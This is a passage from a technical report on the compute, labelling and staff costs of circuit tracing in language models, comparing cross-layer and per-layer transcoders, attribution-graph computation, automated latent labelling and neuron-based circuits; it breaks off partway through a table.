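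Sharing the budget improves reconstruction only slightly. Zhuo and colleagues also found that unexplained variance falls with dictionary width M as M^−0.16, so a CLT with ten active latents per layer could achieve the same reduction with a dictionary about 14% larger. Reconstruction got worse in the last nine layers because they lost most of their active latents. The improvement in the replacement score is more useful for circuit tracing.

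Lindsey and colleagues found that JumpReLU performed best for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2, so it may have performed poorly here because it is hard to tune.

The width exponent also limits how much widening a CLT reduces the unexplained variance. Doubling the width lowers it by 11%, so halving it would take about 76 times as many latents.

### Whether a CLT is worth more than PLTs

A CLT has to produce better graphs than PLTs to justify its extra parameters. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difference with graphs from CLTs and PLTs that have 10 million latents each:

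| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length from prompt to output | 2.3 steps | 3.7 steps |

These figures come from individual example prompts and aren't matched for training compute. On an 18-layer model, a CLT takes nearly five times as much dense compute as PLTs with the same number of latents.

The CLT's higher replacement score seems to come mostly from its shorter paths. If each step preserves a share of the influence equal to the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are:

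CLT: 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60

PLTs: 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

Both are close to the reported scores. This is only a rough check, because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts. The check suggests the CLT explains each step about as well as the PLTs do, but has fewer steps where errors can enter.

Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs trained with the same compute as PLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. CLTs need far fewer latents to reach a given quality, which offsets the compute used by their extra decoders. Anthropic got these results without sparse kernels, which would save more compute for CLTs than for PLTs. Lindsey and colleagues found that, on GPT-2, CLTs generally outperformed PLTs with the same number of parameters, but they describe the PLTs as "not dramatically worse".

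The main argument against CLTs is that their shorter paths may leave out steps the model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen latents, all of which the CLT reduces to latents at layer 1. The CLT graph is easier to read, but it leaves out an interaction shown in the PLT graph, where Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent and the two groups then reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model works this way too, the CLT misrepresents its mechanism.

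The training objective encourages such shortcuts because the CLT can use fewer active latents by predicting a later layer's output directly from an early layer, even if the model computes it in several steps. Anthropic's sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of a latent's decoder vectors. A latent that writes equally strongly to four layers has a combined length only twice that of a latent that writes to one layer at the same strength, while four separate latents would incur four penalties. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so extra decoders don't count toward the limit. In Qwen3-8B, layer 3 had 13.8 active latents per token although its output was easy to reconstruct, which fits this explanation.

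PLTs for a 26-layer model take a seventh of the dense compute of a CLT with the same number of latents. A team that has trained a CLT can therefore train PLTs with relatively little extra compute and use them to check whether an important graph is missing intermediate steps. If it can train only one type, PLTs are the safer choice for questions about intermediate steps, and a CLT is better for short graphs with fewer error nodes.

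### Cheaper designs between PLTs and CLTs

A skip transcoder adds a direct linear connection from the MLP block's input to its predicted output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The skip connection handles the linear part of the computation, so the latents only have to model the rest. It adds hidden size² weights per layer, which increases the parameter count of PLTs with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B by 1.5%. It can also carry an early latent's output through later layers, so it might provide some of a CLT's benefits with only slightly more parameters than PLTs.

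Skip connections reduce reconstruction error, but the evidence that they improve attribution graphs is mixed. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested three widths from 32,768 to 131,072 latents. At each width, skip transcoders harmed the model's predictions less than ordinary transcoders or SAEs, and their latents scored higher for interpretability. But when Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs for GPT-2, skip connections reduced the reconstruction error without improving the replacement score. They suspect that the connections also carry forward errors from earlier layers. McDougall and colleagues got a better result on Gemma 3 1B, where skip connections concentrated the influence in fewer latents for both transcoders and CLTs, but they show this for only one prompt. It is therefore worth comparing graphs as well as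 reconstruction error before adopting skip connections.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested incremental CLTs, in which all the latents that write to a layer share that layer's decoders. Each latent has one encoder and one decoder per layer, and its strength at a layer is the sum of its encoders' outputs so far. Incremental CLTs take no more FLOP than PLTs with the same total number of latents. Without a skip connection, they performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. With a skip connection, they matched ordinary CLTs, but the researchers were still investigating this result.

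Two other ideas could reduce the number of decoder weights, but these studies report no results for either. Lindsey and colleagues suggest limiting how many layers a latent can write to. With at most five decoders per latent, a CLT for Gemma 2 9B would have about a quarter of the parameters, and latents could not write directly to distant layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest giving each latent one decoder and learning a linear map between each pair of layers that all latents share. For Gemma 2 2B, the maps would need about 1.7 billion weights, compared with 60 billion for separate decoders.

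End-to-end fine-tuning has been less promising. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned skip PLTs on GPT-2 to match the original model's predictions. The KL divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

For some models, a group can use a published CLT instead of training one. Hanna and Piotrowski, in *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, provide a CLT for Gemma 2 2B with about 98,000 latents per layer, or about 2.5 million in total, which is more than in Anthropic's estimate for the same model. Training a CLT of this size on 1 billion tokens would take about 270 H100 hours at 50% efficiency, or nearly 2,000 at the efficiency of the CLT-Forge run.

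## Computing an attribution graph for one prompt

With a trained CLT or set of PLTs, computing a graph for a single sentence takes seconds or minutes on one GPU. But the full computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, so documents and long chains of reasoning need shortcuts.

### From a prompt to a matrix of edges

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in these steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record the activations at every layer.
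2. Run the encoders on those activations to find the active latents and their strengths.
3. Replace each MLP block's output with the transcoders' reconstruction plus an error term that makes up the difference. On this prompt, the model's output stays exactly the same.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors, which rescale each activation before a block reads it. From here on, the program treats them as constants.
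5. Choose a target, which is either an active latent or a candidate output token, and run one backward pass from it. This gives the direct effect of every earlier latent, input token and error node on the target, and fills one row of a matrix.
6. Repeat for the other targets.
7. Score how much each node influences the output, and prune the rest.

Freezing makes every direct effect linear, so the edges are exact for this prompt, but they leave out any effect a latent has on attention patterns.

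The weight of an edge is the source latent's strength, a_s, multiplied by its effect on the target per unit of strength. Written out in full, that effect is a sum over layers:

A(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t

Here d_s(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. J(ℓ→t) is a matrix that adds up every route from the source's position at layer ℓ to the target. The sum runs over layers, from the source's own layer to the last one before the target. With PLTs, the sum has only one term.

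At a hidden size of 7,168, J has 51 million entries for each pair of places in the model, so computing it directly would be impractical. The backward pass instead carries e_t from the target back through the frozen model, which gives the product J(ℓ→t) e_t at every earlier layer and position at once. Each edge then needs only a dot product with the source's decoder vectors.

### Scoring influence and pruning

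An edge shows only a direct effect, but the "Dallas" latents also promote "Austin" indirectly, through "Texas". To count both, the program takes the absolute value of every edge and divides each row by its sum, so that the inputs to each target add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, A² gives the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

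I is the identity matrix. The series is finite because edges only run forward through the layers. A node's score is its influence on each candidate output token, weighted by that token's probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a Texas latent and 40% from a Dallas latent. The Texas latent gets half of its own input from the Dallas latent and half from an error node. The Dallas latent's influence is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is more than the Texas latent's 0.6, even though the Dallas latent has a weaker direct edge to "Austin".

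The program keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. This pruning typically cuts the number of nodes 10-fold and the number of edges 500-fold, but a graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

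Pruning a finished graph makes it faster to read but saves no GPU time, because the program has already computed everything it discards. Lindsey and colleagues found that the best sparse graphs come from using transcoders that are less sparse than the final graph and then pruning. They recommend a training L0 about 5 to 10 times the number of latents per token wanted after pruning. The full graph then needs about 5 to 10 times as many backward passes as the remaining latents alone would.

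### Why the cost grows with the square of the length

The number of backward passes is roughly the number of active latents, which is the prompt length n times L0. For PLTs, L0 has to include the active latents of all layers. Each pass also gets longer with the prompt, because it covers every token. It needs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, since the program doesn't compute any changes to the weights. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound:

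FLOP ≤ (n × L0) × (2 × active parameters × n)

As an example, take a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2, and an L0 of 235, as in Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A prompt of 100 tokens has 23,500 active latents:

23,500 × 2 × 32 billion × 100 = 1.5e17 FLOP, or 5 minutes of one H100 at 50% efficiency

The table extends this estimate to longer prompts. The edge matrix stores four bytes for each pair of latents. The last column gives the figures when the program is limited to 7,500 targets, a shortcut explained below.

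| Prompt length | Active latents | Full graph | Edge matrix | Graph with 7,500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 23,500 | 5 minutes | 2.2 GB | 1.6 minutes |
| 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | 8.4 hours | 220 GB | 16 minutes |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.35 million | 835 hours | 22 TB | 2.7 hours |

A prompt 100 times as long takes 10,000 times the compute. At $2 per H100 hour, the full graph costs about 17 cents for a 100-token prompt and $1,700 for a 10,000-token prompt.

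The true amount of arithmetic should be lower. The backward pass stops at the MLP outputs, and within frozen attention it goes through only two of the four weight matrices. In a standard transformer, those two hold about a sixth of a layer's weights. Targets early in the prompt or in the model also have fewer possible sources. However, the formula leaves out the work of moving information between token positions, which is a larger share of each pass for longer prompts.

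### Batching, partial loading and adaptive graphs

Running the passes one at a time would leave most of the GPU's computing capacity unused. On the 11-token Dallas prompt, each two-byte weight is used for only 22 FLOP per pass, or 11 FLOP per byte, while an H100 can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte. A single pass would therefore run at less than 4% of peak speed. According to its documentation by Hanna and colleagues, the *circuit-tracer* library runs 256 targets together by default, so the GPU can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Larger batches need more memory, so GPUs with less memory have to use smaller ones.

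Loading only the active latents' decoders saves even more memory. The CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 2.5 million latents has about 160 GB of decoder weights at two bytes each. If 200 latents are active on each of the 11 tokens, the graph needs only about 140 MB of those weights. Hanna and colleagues keep the decoders on disk by default and load them when needed, so the model and its transcoders take up about as much GPU memory as the model alone.

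The largest saving in compute comes from building the graph adaptively:

1. The program computes the edges into the output tokens.
2. It estimates the influence of every latent found so far. Latents whose inputs it hasn't computed count as error nodes.
3. It runs backward passes from the most influential of these and updates the estimates.
4. It stops when it reaches a set number of latents.

*circuit-tracer* stops at 7,500 targets by default, so compute grows in proportion to prompt length instead of its square. At 10,000 tokens, this takes about 310 times less compute than the full graph. The matrix also shrinks to about 70 GB, with 7,500 rows and 2.35 million possible sources per row.

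Influence seems to be a good basis for choosing latents. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each latent in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence predicted the change better than the strength of the latent's direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the latent's activation.

It is less clear how many latents a long prompt needs. A limit of 7,500 covers about a third of the active latents at 100 tokens, but only 0.3% at 10,000. That may be enough if the computation is concentrated at a few token positions, but Lindsey and colleagues list this as an open question. A team can test whether the limit is high enough by doubling it and checking how much the replacement score rises.

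### What circuit-tracer needs in practice

Published measurements mostly cover short prompts and models of up to 14 billion parameters. The clearest timings come from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used *circuit-tracer* to study whether Qwen3 models choose a later word before writing the "a" or "an" that precedes it. The attribution step took from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

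For a prompt of about 30 tokens and 7,500 targets, the upper-bound formula gives 13 seconds for the 14-billion-parameter model on an H100. The measured time is five to ten times as long, so overheads such as loading weights add more time than skipping the MLP blocks saves. A graph that takes two minutes costs about 7 cents.

The experiments needed at least 40 GB of GPU memory and ran faster with 80 GB. On an Nvidia H200 with 140 GB, they took about one GPU-day. The study recommends 3 TB of disk space, because its transcoders have 163,840 latents per layer and each graph is large.

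Gemma 2 2B needs much less memory, and Hanna and colleagues support it on Google Colab's free T4 GPUs.

Longer inputs quickly become a problem on one GPU. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used graphs from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to predict whether code the model wrote was correct. It limited each graph to 8,192 latents, processed 64 targets at a time and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, about a paragraph.

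*circuit-tracer* is built for models that fit entirely on one GPU. Its documentation now lists transcoders for models as large as Gemma 3 27B and a CLT for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model. The Gemma 3 models require an alternative backend that supports most models on Hugging Face but is slower and uses more memory. Teams that train their own CLT with CLT-Forge can also use *circuit-tracer*, because Draye and colleagues built in a conversion to the *circuit-tracer* format.

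Tracing thousands of prompts is affordable if the prompts are short. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts through Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four H100s. That is 8.6 GPU seconds per prompt, or about half a cent. They used the model's own neurons instead of transcoder latents, so they had no dictionary to load. One backward pass from the five most likely output tokens scored all the neurons, and the program computed edges only for those that contributed more than 0.5% of the total. They also processed several prompts at once on each GPU. To trace Qwen3 32B, they split the model across GPUs.

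Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on only 260 prompts because of the compute required. A team that needs statistics over many prompts should therefore measure the time per graph before choosing a sample size.

### Hosted graphs for users without a GPU

Neuronpedia can generate graphs on its own servers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced this service together with the library. A user types a prompt and gets a graph to explore and share "a few seconds later", according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. By the time Lindsey and colleagues published their review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

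Hanna and colleagues list Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B as the models available for on-demand graphs. The site also supplies machine-written descriptions of the latents and lets users run interventions. This is enough for teaching or testing an idea on a few prompts. Researchers who need another model, a custom dictionary or thousands of graphs have to run the library themselves.

### Reasoning traces

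An attribution graph explains one output token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. One full matrix for a 10,000-token trace would be enough to explain every token in it, with an extra backward pass for each candidate output. Later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so the edges into a latent stay the same whichever output the team wants to explain. In the example above, that would still take more than 835 H100 hours.

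Recent studies explain selected parts of the reasoning instead. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph per reasoning step, using a greedy search that follows the strongest connections back from the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into compact graphs for whole sentences.

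With 7,500 targets per graph, 20 graphs spaced evenly through the 10,000-token trace would take about 28 H100 hours, or $56. But the team has to decide in advance which tokens matter, and may miss the step where the reasoning went wrong.

### The added cost of explaining attention

A graph computed with frozen attention can omit the most important part of a computation. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads the model to predict "Sally" again, but not that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". On multiple-choice questions, the graph also omits how the model recognised the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which such omissions made their graphs "essentially useless", and a larger dictionary for the MLP blocks wouldn't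 help.

Explaining an attention pattern takes more work because it depends on pairs of latents, one at the query position and one at the key position. With 235 active latents at each position, an attention head has up to 235², or about 55,000, latent pairs for each pair of positions. A 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of positions, including each position paired with itself, so there are up to 280 million latent pairs per head. A program can reduce this number by examining only the attention links that carry important edges.

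Making the model's attention sparser also reduces the number of links to examine. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this by training GPT-2 further. Accounting for 90% of the attention's contribution to an average edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. But the method requires this extra training, and the resulting graphs describe the modified model.

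OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces the attention blocks with sparse, interpretable units and the MLP blocks with transcoders, without changing the underlying model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, so users can try them without training anything. For any other model, a team would have to train a second set of dictionaries for the attention blocks, and each active attention unit would add a possible target to the graph.

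## Labelling latents, reading graphs and engineering time

A graph for a short prompt costs a few cents to compute, but a researcher may need hours to understand it. Labels save time because a node marked "Texas" is quicker to read than a numbered latent with a page of example texts. A language model can label a million latents for a few hundred dollars. Grouping the latents and testing the proposed mechanism still takes people much longer.

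### How automated labelling works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the pipeline that EleutherAI uses:

1. The program runs the model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of text and records where each latent activates.
2. For each latent, it picks 40 passages of 32 tokens and marks the tokens on which the latent is active, along with its strength.
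3. A language model, in this case Llama 3.1 70B, describes what the passages have in common.
4. A scoring model gets the description and some new passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent.

The scoring step also needs passages where the latent is inactive. Suppose a latent activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and its label is "the word stop". The label fits every passage that activates the latent, but it also fits many that don't.

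Labels based only on the passages that activate a latent most strongly were too narrow. Labels based on passages from the whole range of activation strengths scored better but were sometimes vague.

Labelling rare latents takes more text. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents, 15% never activated in 10 million tokens. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% did not activate. Finding 40 passages about a concept that appears once in a million tokens takes about 40 million tokens, and finding 40 about one that appears once in a billion takes about 40 billion.

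For most latents, this search takes little compute because it uses only the encoder. For 30 million latents and a hidden size of 3,584, an estimate for 10 million tokens is:

2 × 30 million × 3,584 × 10 million = 2.2e18 FLOP, or 1.2 H100 hours

With 40 billion tokens, the same search would take about 4,800 H100 hours. These figures exclude the language model's own forward passes.

### Collecting every latent's examples in one pass

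People use the same kind of evidence to label latents by hand. In Ameisen and colleagues' interface, each latent has a page that shows the passages that activate it most strongly, followed by weaker examples down to zero. Highlighting shows how strongly the latent activates on each token. The page also lists the output tokens that the latent directly promotes or suppresses, which is mostly useful for latents in later layers.

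Draye and colleagues built CLT-Forge to create all the pages in a single pass, because searching the text separately for each of a million latents would be far too slow. Each worker process holds the encoder vectors for some of the latents on its GPU, reads through the activations, and keeps a running list of the passages that activate each latent most strongly. During the same pass it summarises the most common tokens, and it can then write the labelling prompts automatically. Each worker saves its results in its own database, and the program merges the databases at the end, which avoids writing millions of small files.

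The lists take up little memory. Storing 40 passages per latent, with eight bytes for each passage's position and strength, takes 320 MB for a million latents and 9.6 GB for 30 million. Keeping only the strongest passages risks producing the narrow labels that Paulo and colleagues found, but a program could also keep a random sample of weaker ones in the same pass.

### The price of a million labels

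In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. The formula for labelling alone is:

cost = latents × tokens per latent × price per token

Each label took 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens. EleutherAI's figures for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, imply prices of about $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. A million labels therefore cost:

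963 × $0.15 + 30 × $0.60 = $162

Running an open model with 70 billion parameters on rented GPUs would cost about the same. It needs 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 tokens × 1 million latents = 1.4e20 FLOP, or 78 H100 hours, which is $156 at $2 per hour.

Paulo and colleagues give a similar figure of $200 per million latents, but this may be too low for their own settings. The 40 passages they use for each latent contain 1,280 tokens in total. At the $0.34 per million tokens implied by their scoring costs, the passages alone would cost $435 per million latents.

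*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) gives more recent prices for an agent that tests and revises its own labels. With GPT-4o mini, the agent costs $6 per thousand latents, 34 times as much as single labels from the same model. Single labels therefore cost about $0.18 per thousand latents, almost the same as in 2024. With frontier models, the agent is projected to cost up to $125 per thousand latents. The table assumes that the ratio of 34 also holds for frontier models, and that the 2024 token prices still apply to scoring with GPT-4o mini.

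| | 1 million latents | 30 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| One label each, GPT-4o mini | $180 | $5,300 |
| One label each, frontier model | $3,700 | $110,000 |
| Agent, GPT-4o mini | $6,000 | $180,000 |
| Agent, frontier model | $125,000 | $3.8 million |
| Scoring on 100 passages, GPT-4o mini | $3,100 | $93,000 |

Labelling all 30 million latents of Anthropic's largest Haiku CLT once with a small model would cost about 2% of the $250,000 estimated earlier for training it. Checking all the labels would cost far more than writing them.

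Actual bills can be much higher than these estimates. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 latents, $5 for labels and $45 for scores. The labels cost about $0.009 each, roughly 50 times the cheapest rate in the table. A more expensive model or longer passages could explain the difference. Labelling a few hundred latents and checking the bill is worthwhile before committing to a million.

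### Choosing what to score and what to label

The choice of scoring method affects the budget more than the labelling does. The costs below are for 100 passages per latent at 2024 prices, with Llama 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding. Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels.

| Method | The scorer's task | Cost per million latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
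|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $6,760 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Decide whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage | $5,880 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | Predict the latent's strength on every token | $36,000 to $187,000 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | Compare the label and the passage as vectors | $500 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing scores agree best with human judgments, and fuzzing costs at most a fifth as much as simulation. Embedding is cheap enough for a first pass over a whole dictionary, but its low correlation with human judgments makes it a poor basis for trusting an individual label.

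A team can estimate a dictionary's overall quality by scoring a sample of its latents rather than all of them. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, evaluates up to 1,000 latents per SAE. A random sample of that size estimates the share of latents with good labels to within about 3 percentage points. Scoring 1,000 latents by fuzzing would cost about $3 with GPT-4o mini.

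For circuit tracing, a team can also wait until a latent appears in a graph before labelling it. If each of 1,000 pruned graphs contained 500 latents, with no overlap, the team would need 500,000 labels. A frontier model could write them for $1,850, compared with $110,000 for all 30 million latents. Labelling the whole dictionary makes more sense if researchers want to search it for, say, every latent related to deception.

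### Why people still check the labels

A more expensive model doesn't necessarily write better labels. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to human labels. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the cost without significantly improving the scores. These results are from 2024, so they may not hold for current models.

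This is consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' preference for human labels, because a label can predict where a latent activates and still miss its role in a graph. EleutherAI describes a latent that activates on unrelated function words and punctuation. Given only the text, the labelling model found no useful pattern. When also given the information that the latent promotes "she", "her" and "herself", the model identified its role as producing female pronouns. Neuronpedia has since released a labelling method that includes the promoted tokens, and reports that this method is better at identifying such latents.

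Human labels can be wrong too. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they at first labelled one latent as representing any sum ending in 5, but it represented only adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label by checking the latent on every sum of two numbers below 100. Researchers have no such complete test for concepts like refusal or harm, so mistakes in their labels are harder to find.

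### Hours per graph

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding a circuit takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Anthropic's researchers found that only about one in four graphs gives satisfying insight, so if each graph takes three hours, one finding takes about 12 hours. At an assumed $75 per hour, that is $900 of staff time, compared with less than $1 of GPU time for four short graphs. The actual cost may be lower, because researchers can abandon an unpromising graph early.

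Much of the effort goes into grouping latents into supernodes. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model must complete an acronym for a name that includes the word "Digital". Three latents respond to "digital" in different contexts, but the acronym depends only on the word starting with D, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode. The differences between the three might matter on another prompt. The researchers tried clustering latents automatically by their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They call the manual work "labor-intensive" and think it probably loses information.

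A wider dictionary can add to this work. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, because each latent covered only some of the contexts. Latents became more specific as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grew, so a team that trains a larger CLT may also have more latents to group by hand. A smaller CLT would require less grouping but capture less of the model's computation.

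### Team size and engineering work

Author lists give a rough idea of how many people these projects involve:

| Project | Authors |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's circuit-tracing paper | 27, including 8 core contributors |
| CLT-Forge | 11 |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | 6 |
| *circuit-tracer* | 4 |

Author counts are a poor measure of effort, because they don't show how long anyone worked and they leave out supporting staff. Ameisen and colleagues thank separate teams at Anthropic for training the models and running the computing cluster. The author lists also overlap, since two of the four people who wrote the *circuit-tracer* paper also worked on Anthropic's paper. McDougall and colleagues say *Gemma Scope 2* was harder to engineer than the first suite, partly because of the multi-layer dictionaries, yet only six people wrote the report.

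Salaries could exceed the cost of compute. If Anthropic's eight core contributors each spent six months on the project, at an assumed $300,000 per person per year, their time cost $1.2 million. That is nearly five times the estimate for training the largest Haiku CLT.

The teams that reproduced Anthropic's work describe several engineering problems, but don't rank them by the time they took. Lindsey and colleagues discuss storing and shuffling activations, fitting the optimiser state into memory, and splitting a CLT across GPUs. Tuning was also difficult. With JumpReLU, the learning rate and two settings of the sparsity penalty affect one another, and a bad combination leaves many latents dead. An extra loss term can keep latents active, but it can also hide the problem by keeping useless ones active.

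A small team can get most of the benefit of a custom GPU kernel without writing one, by choosing the right storage format in PyTorch. Lindsey and colleagues timed several ways to multiply sparse activations by a decoder with about 524,000 latents. PyTorch's standard routine took 8.35 seconds with one storage format and 0.87 seconds with another, while OpenAI's custom kernel took 0.84 seconds. In the backward pass, the faster PyTorch format took 1.96 seconds and OpenAI's kernel took 3.62 seconds.

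Draye and colleagues call the analysis after training "a major bottleneck" because researchers have had to combine separate tools for finding examples, writing labels and viewing graphs. CLT-Forge puts these steps in one library, and its interface lets users group latents and test the effect of changing a whole group. The *circuit-tracer* project, led by participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme with the research group Decode Research, also means later teams don't have to write their own graph software.

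### What AI agents have changed so far

The clearest measured saving from agents is in labelling. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* uses 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens per latent. It proposes explanations, tests them against the latent's real activations and records the alternatives it tried. It can also detect latents that respond to several unrelated concepts. If a person needed five minutes per latent, a million latents would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 working years. Using the agent for the same million would cost $6,000 with GPT-4o mini. The cost was measured on only 26 latents, so it could differ in a large run.

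Automated grouping has also worked well on the questions about capitals described earlier, but that result measures accuracy, not the hours it saves researchers.

Neuronpedia (2026) reports from first-hand experience that building an interpretability tool or starting a research project with frontier models is "often a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". This makes custom viewers and analysis scripts much more accessible to small groups. This experience is weaker evidence about distributed CLT training, where a test run can occupy many GPUs and a mistake may show up only as dead latents or a poor graph.

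In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed automating graph reading as an open problem. They also suggested measuring the time from observing a new behaviour to finding and validating the correct explanation. Measuring this time with and without an AI agent would show how much of the 12 hours per finding the agent can save.

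## Cheaper substitutes, and whether large dictionaries are worth their price

A team that builds its circuit graphs from the model's own neurons doesn't have to train, store or load a dictionary. Other teams save money by training dictionaries for only a few layers, or only for the changes that fine-tuning made to a model. Some researchers doubt that dictionaries are useful enough to justify the field's spending on them.

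### Tracing circuits in neurons

In the MLP blocks of most recent models, each neuron computes two numbers from its input, a gate g and a value u. Its activation is

a = σ(g) × u

where σ passes large positive gates through almost unchanged and suppresses negative ones. The block's output is the sum of its neurons' output directions, each multiplied by that neuron's activation.

Earlier comparisons with SAEs usually treated the numbers in the output vector as the neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the activations a instead, which makes circuits about 100 times smaller. The suggested explanation is that σ acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model to align concepts with single neurons, while nothing encourages such alignment in the output vector.

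The main test uses Llama 3.1 8B and phrases such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" and not "is". The score m is the difference between the two verbs' logits. To test a circuit C, the program sets every neuron outside it to its average activation and calculates

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. In the reverse test, the program averages out the circuit and keeps everything else, and the ideal score is 0.

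The attribution method, RelP, chooses the neurons as follows:

1. It freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each gate. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed values, so that the contributions still add up correctly from layer to layer.
2. One backward pass from m gives the gradient for every neuron.
3. It multiplies each gradient by the difference between the neuron's activation on "The parents" and on "The parent".
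4. It keeps the neurons with the highest scores.

Integrated gradients, the more common method, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and needed ten backward passes in this test. RelP needed only one backward pass and found smaller circuits.

About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, which matches the sparsity of SAEs from *Llama Scope*. The SAE circuits could also include error nodes, which may have made them look smaller than they should. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on another way to find circuits, explains that a poor SAE leaves more information in its error node, so its circuit appears to need fewer latents.

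The connections between neurons are less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, RelP needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, far too many for a person to read.

On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups Anthropic had found with a CLT. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. On most of the 50 questions about capitals, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the neurons matter, although choosing 23 of 257 by hand makes the circuit look tidier than it is.

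The choice of attribution method seems to matter little for the strongest neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applied both methods to Pythia-1B, and 44 of the top 50 neurons were the same.

Neurons also cost less to label. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, or 918,000 units if positive and negative activations get separate labels. At the earlier price of $180 per million, labeling all 918,000 units would cost about $165.

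### How much of a transcoder the model already contains

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined what transcoders add to the MLP neurons. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and kept only the strongest few dozen on each token. They compared these units with the latents of 13 published transcoders, including two CLTs. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder point in nearly the same directions as those of a single neuron.

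The table shows how common these latents are. The first two columns of figures come from a layer two-thirds of the way through each model and use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.6. The last column uses a threshold of 0.7 and averages over the second half of the layers.

| Model | Share of latents | Share of activations | Share of activations, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
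| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
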